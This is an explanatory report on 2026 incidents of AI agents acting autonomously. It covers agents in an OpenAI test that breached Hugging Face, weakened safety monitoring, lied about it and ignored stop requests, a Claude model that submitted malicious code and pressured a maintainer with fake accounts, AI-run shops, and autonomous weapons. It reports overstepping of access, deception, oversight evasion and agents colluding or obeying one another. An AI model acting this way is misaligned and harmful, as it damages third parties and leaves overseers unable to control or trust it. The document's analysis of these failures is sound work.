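Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several login credentials, but finds no evidence that they altered its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data to a public page and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. According to Fortune, a second company, Modal Labs, said an agent had accessed its systems too. Wijk and colleagues specify that the agents got into a workspace rented by a Modal customer, not Modal's own infrastructure.

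Hugging Face shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected computers and reported the attack to law enforcement. AI helped the company detect the intrusion and work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company used an open model on its own computers because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that did not distinguish investigators from attackers, and they refused to help. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build better defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

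OpenAI paused some of its training, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning in tests like this one. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. These figures suggest that people can restrain such agents quite well with existing tools. But an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, and the people leading the response in early July did not know what those signs meant.

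In another case in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). When its staff replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour has improved. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

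By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

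The 19 published cases are few compared with how much the agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of test and training runs. If there were only two billion runs, and all 19 cases came from them, there would be about one published case for every 100 million runs. This is a poor estimate of the true rate, because a single case can involve hundreds of agents and some misbehaviour probably went unnoticed. But the cases are an example of rare errors adding up across many agents.

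### Shops run by AI

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has been testing whether agents can run a business, a task that takes months. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop managed by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on the shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired some of them, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the company's founders thought unlikely.

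The founders were right, although accounts of the loss differ. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on rent and approved staff leave too readily. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, which suggests a loss of about $40,000. Unpaid bills might explain some of the difference, because they add to the loss but don't reduce the cash in the bank.

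A human manager might have lost money too, since many new shops do at first. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, from Good Morning America, reports that the founders put the rent at about $7,500 a month. Four months of rent would be about $30,000, nearly half of the larger loss. Without a similar shop run by a human for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

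The SFGate reporter found an odd mixture of board games, books and soap dispensers in Luna's store, with few snacks and no other customers. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

In August, Luna, an AI store manager, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Most managers would have acted long before the seventeenth late arrival, so Luna was probably too passive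 in this case.

Andon Labs runs a similar trial at a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas started displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing costs were at least as high as the café's revenue.

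Andon Labs has had more success with vending machines. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that an AI-run machine at Anthropic's office had worked so well that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But *Wall Street Journal* reporters deliberately talked another of the company's machines into giving away its whole stock. A vending machine is simpler to run than a shop because it has a few products, no staff and customers who are already in the building. A shop manager also has to work out what strangers might want, remember decisions for months and notice when the plan isn't working.

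These trials are small, and they all come from one company that aims to find out how agents fail. They still suggest that agents are far from able to run ordinary businesses unsupervised, even though models from the same developers can do original security research.

### Weapons that choose targets

Military systems have been making some decisions to fire for decades. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some weapons in service meet this definition, but people usually restrict them to particular targets or places.

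| System | What a person decides | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a gun that defends ships | When to switch on its automatic mode | Which incoming missiles or aircraft to shoot at, and when |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars | Which area to search | Which radar in that area to attack |
| Ukrainian attack drones with automatic guidance | Which target to attack | How to steer during the last part of the flight |

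The first two are narrow systems that have been in use since the twentieth century. The drones are newer and have limited autonomy. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, Kateryna Bondar estimated that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The guidance helps mainly because the drone can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link. A person still picks each target, so an army needs nearly as many operators as before for each drone in the air.

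It is less clear whether drones have chosen and attacked people on their own. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones a year earlier, and that these drones could attack without a connection to an operator. The investigators did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target or killed anyone in this way. The manufacturer said that an operator always had to approve an attack.

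Human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little information with which to overrule the system. They trusted it and fired, killing the two men in the jet. The British inquiry found several causes, including the criteria the system used to identify missiles and a failure of the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly.

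Drones have changed how armies fight, but most of that change has come from cheap aircraft under human control. So far, autonomy has made these weapons more effective without replacing the people who choose targets.

### Below human level, or above it?

The market programs were far below human level in every respect except speed, so they are good evidence that weak systems can do great harm. It is harder to say whether the agents of 2026 were below human level. They were better at finding software flaws than most people, including many who work with computers for a living. In the attack on Hugging Face, they used previously unreported flaws. By working together, they also did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

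Their judgement was much worse. They carried out a serious attack just to find out how a test was marked, and spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. One agent doubted that it had permission to attack, but went ahead because another agent, which had no authority either, told it to. They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

This weakens the earlier claim that people would easily stop an agent less capable than themselves. The agents were below human level in important ways but still got past professional defences, because they were very good at the one skill the attack required. However, Hugging Face caught them within days, and OpenAI had not been using many of the safeguards it already had. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what agents can do when people are not watching closely than of how they would do against fully prepared defenders.

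### Did any of them choose its own ends?

Kagi News (2026) reports that experts who spoke to Reuters did not think the incidents showed machines developing a will of their own. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, was more concerned that agents might pursue the goals people give them in unexpected ways. The Medicare agent is a good example, since it was looking for data on medical spending and broke into a place where it expected to find some.

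The Hugging Face attack is the best candidate for an exception. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. Others volunteered for experiments that could make them fail, so that the rest could learn about the marking software. One could argue that these agents had revised their final goals, which would make them autonomous in Totschnig's strong sense.

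A simpler explanation is that the agents were still trying to pass the test, but had started trying to help other agents pass it too. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes the agents carried this habit into tests where they were supposed to work alone. Over 90% of the agents already active on the shared channel quickly joined the attack, but a few refused on the grounds that it was wrong. Both the cooperation and the refusals were probably habits from training that the agents applied in a situation nobody had planned for.

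The agents took up a goal that no person had given them, because other agents suggested it, and hundreds of them then worked on it for days. Whether we call this a will matters less than one might expect. The agents fell well short of deciding what is worth pursuing in a philosopher's sense, but they were not quite just following instructions either.

### Damage or warning?

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused a financial loss close to Knight Capital's. Knight's system was the least intelligent but did the most measurable damage, because Knight had connected it directly to the market. The 2026 agents mostly reached test data, program files and login credentials, and they were not trying to destroy anything. An attacker who told similar agents to do as much damage as possible might cause much more.

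Their effect on policy has been much larger. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and held back some of its research. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators agreed that it was a major warning and thought it might be the last one we get. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state had to argue this to hold the company responsible for something none of its staff had ordered. The court has not yet ruled on the claim. If California wins, developers would bear more of the cost of their agents' mistakes, as Knight did, and would have a stronger reason to check what the agents are doing.

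These responses are also relevant to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to machines without resisting effectively. Jedlička objected that people would notice and organise. In 2026 governments, companies and researchers responded fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. In Australia, however, the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until 92 days after it happened.
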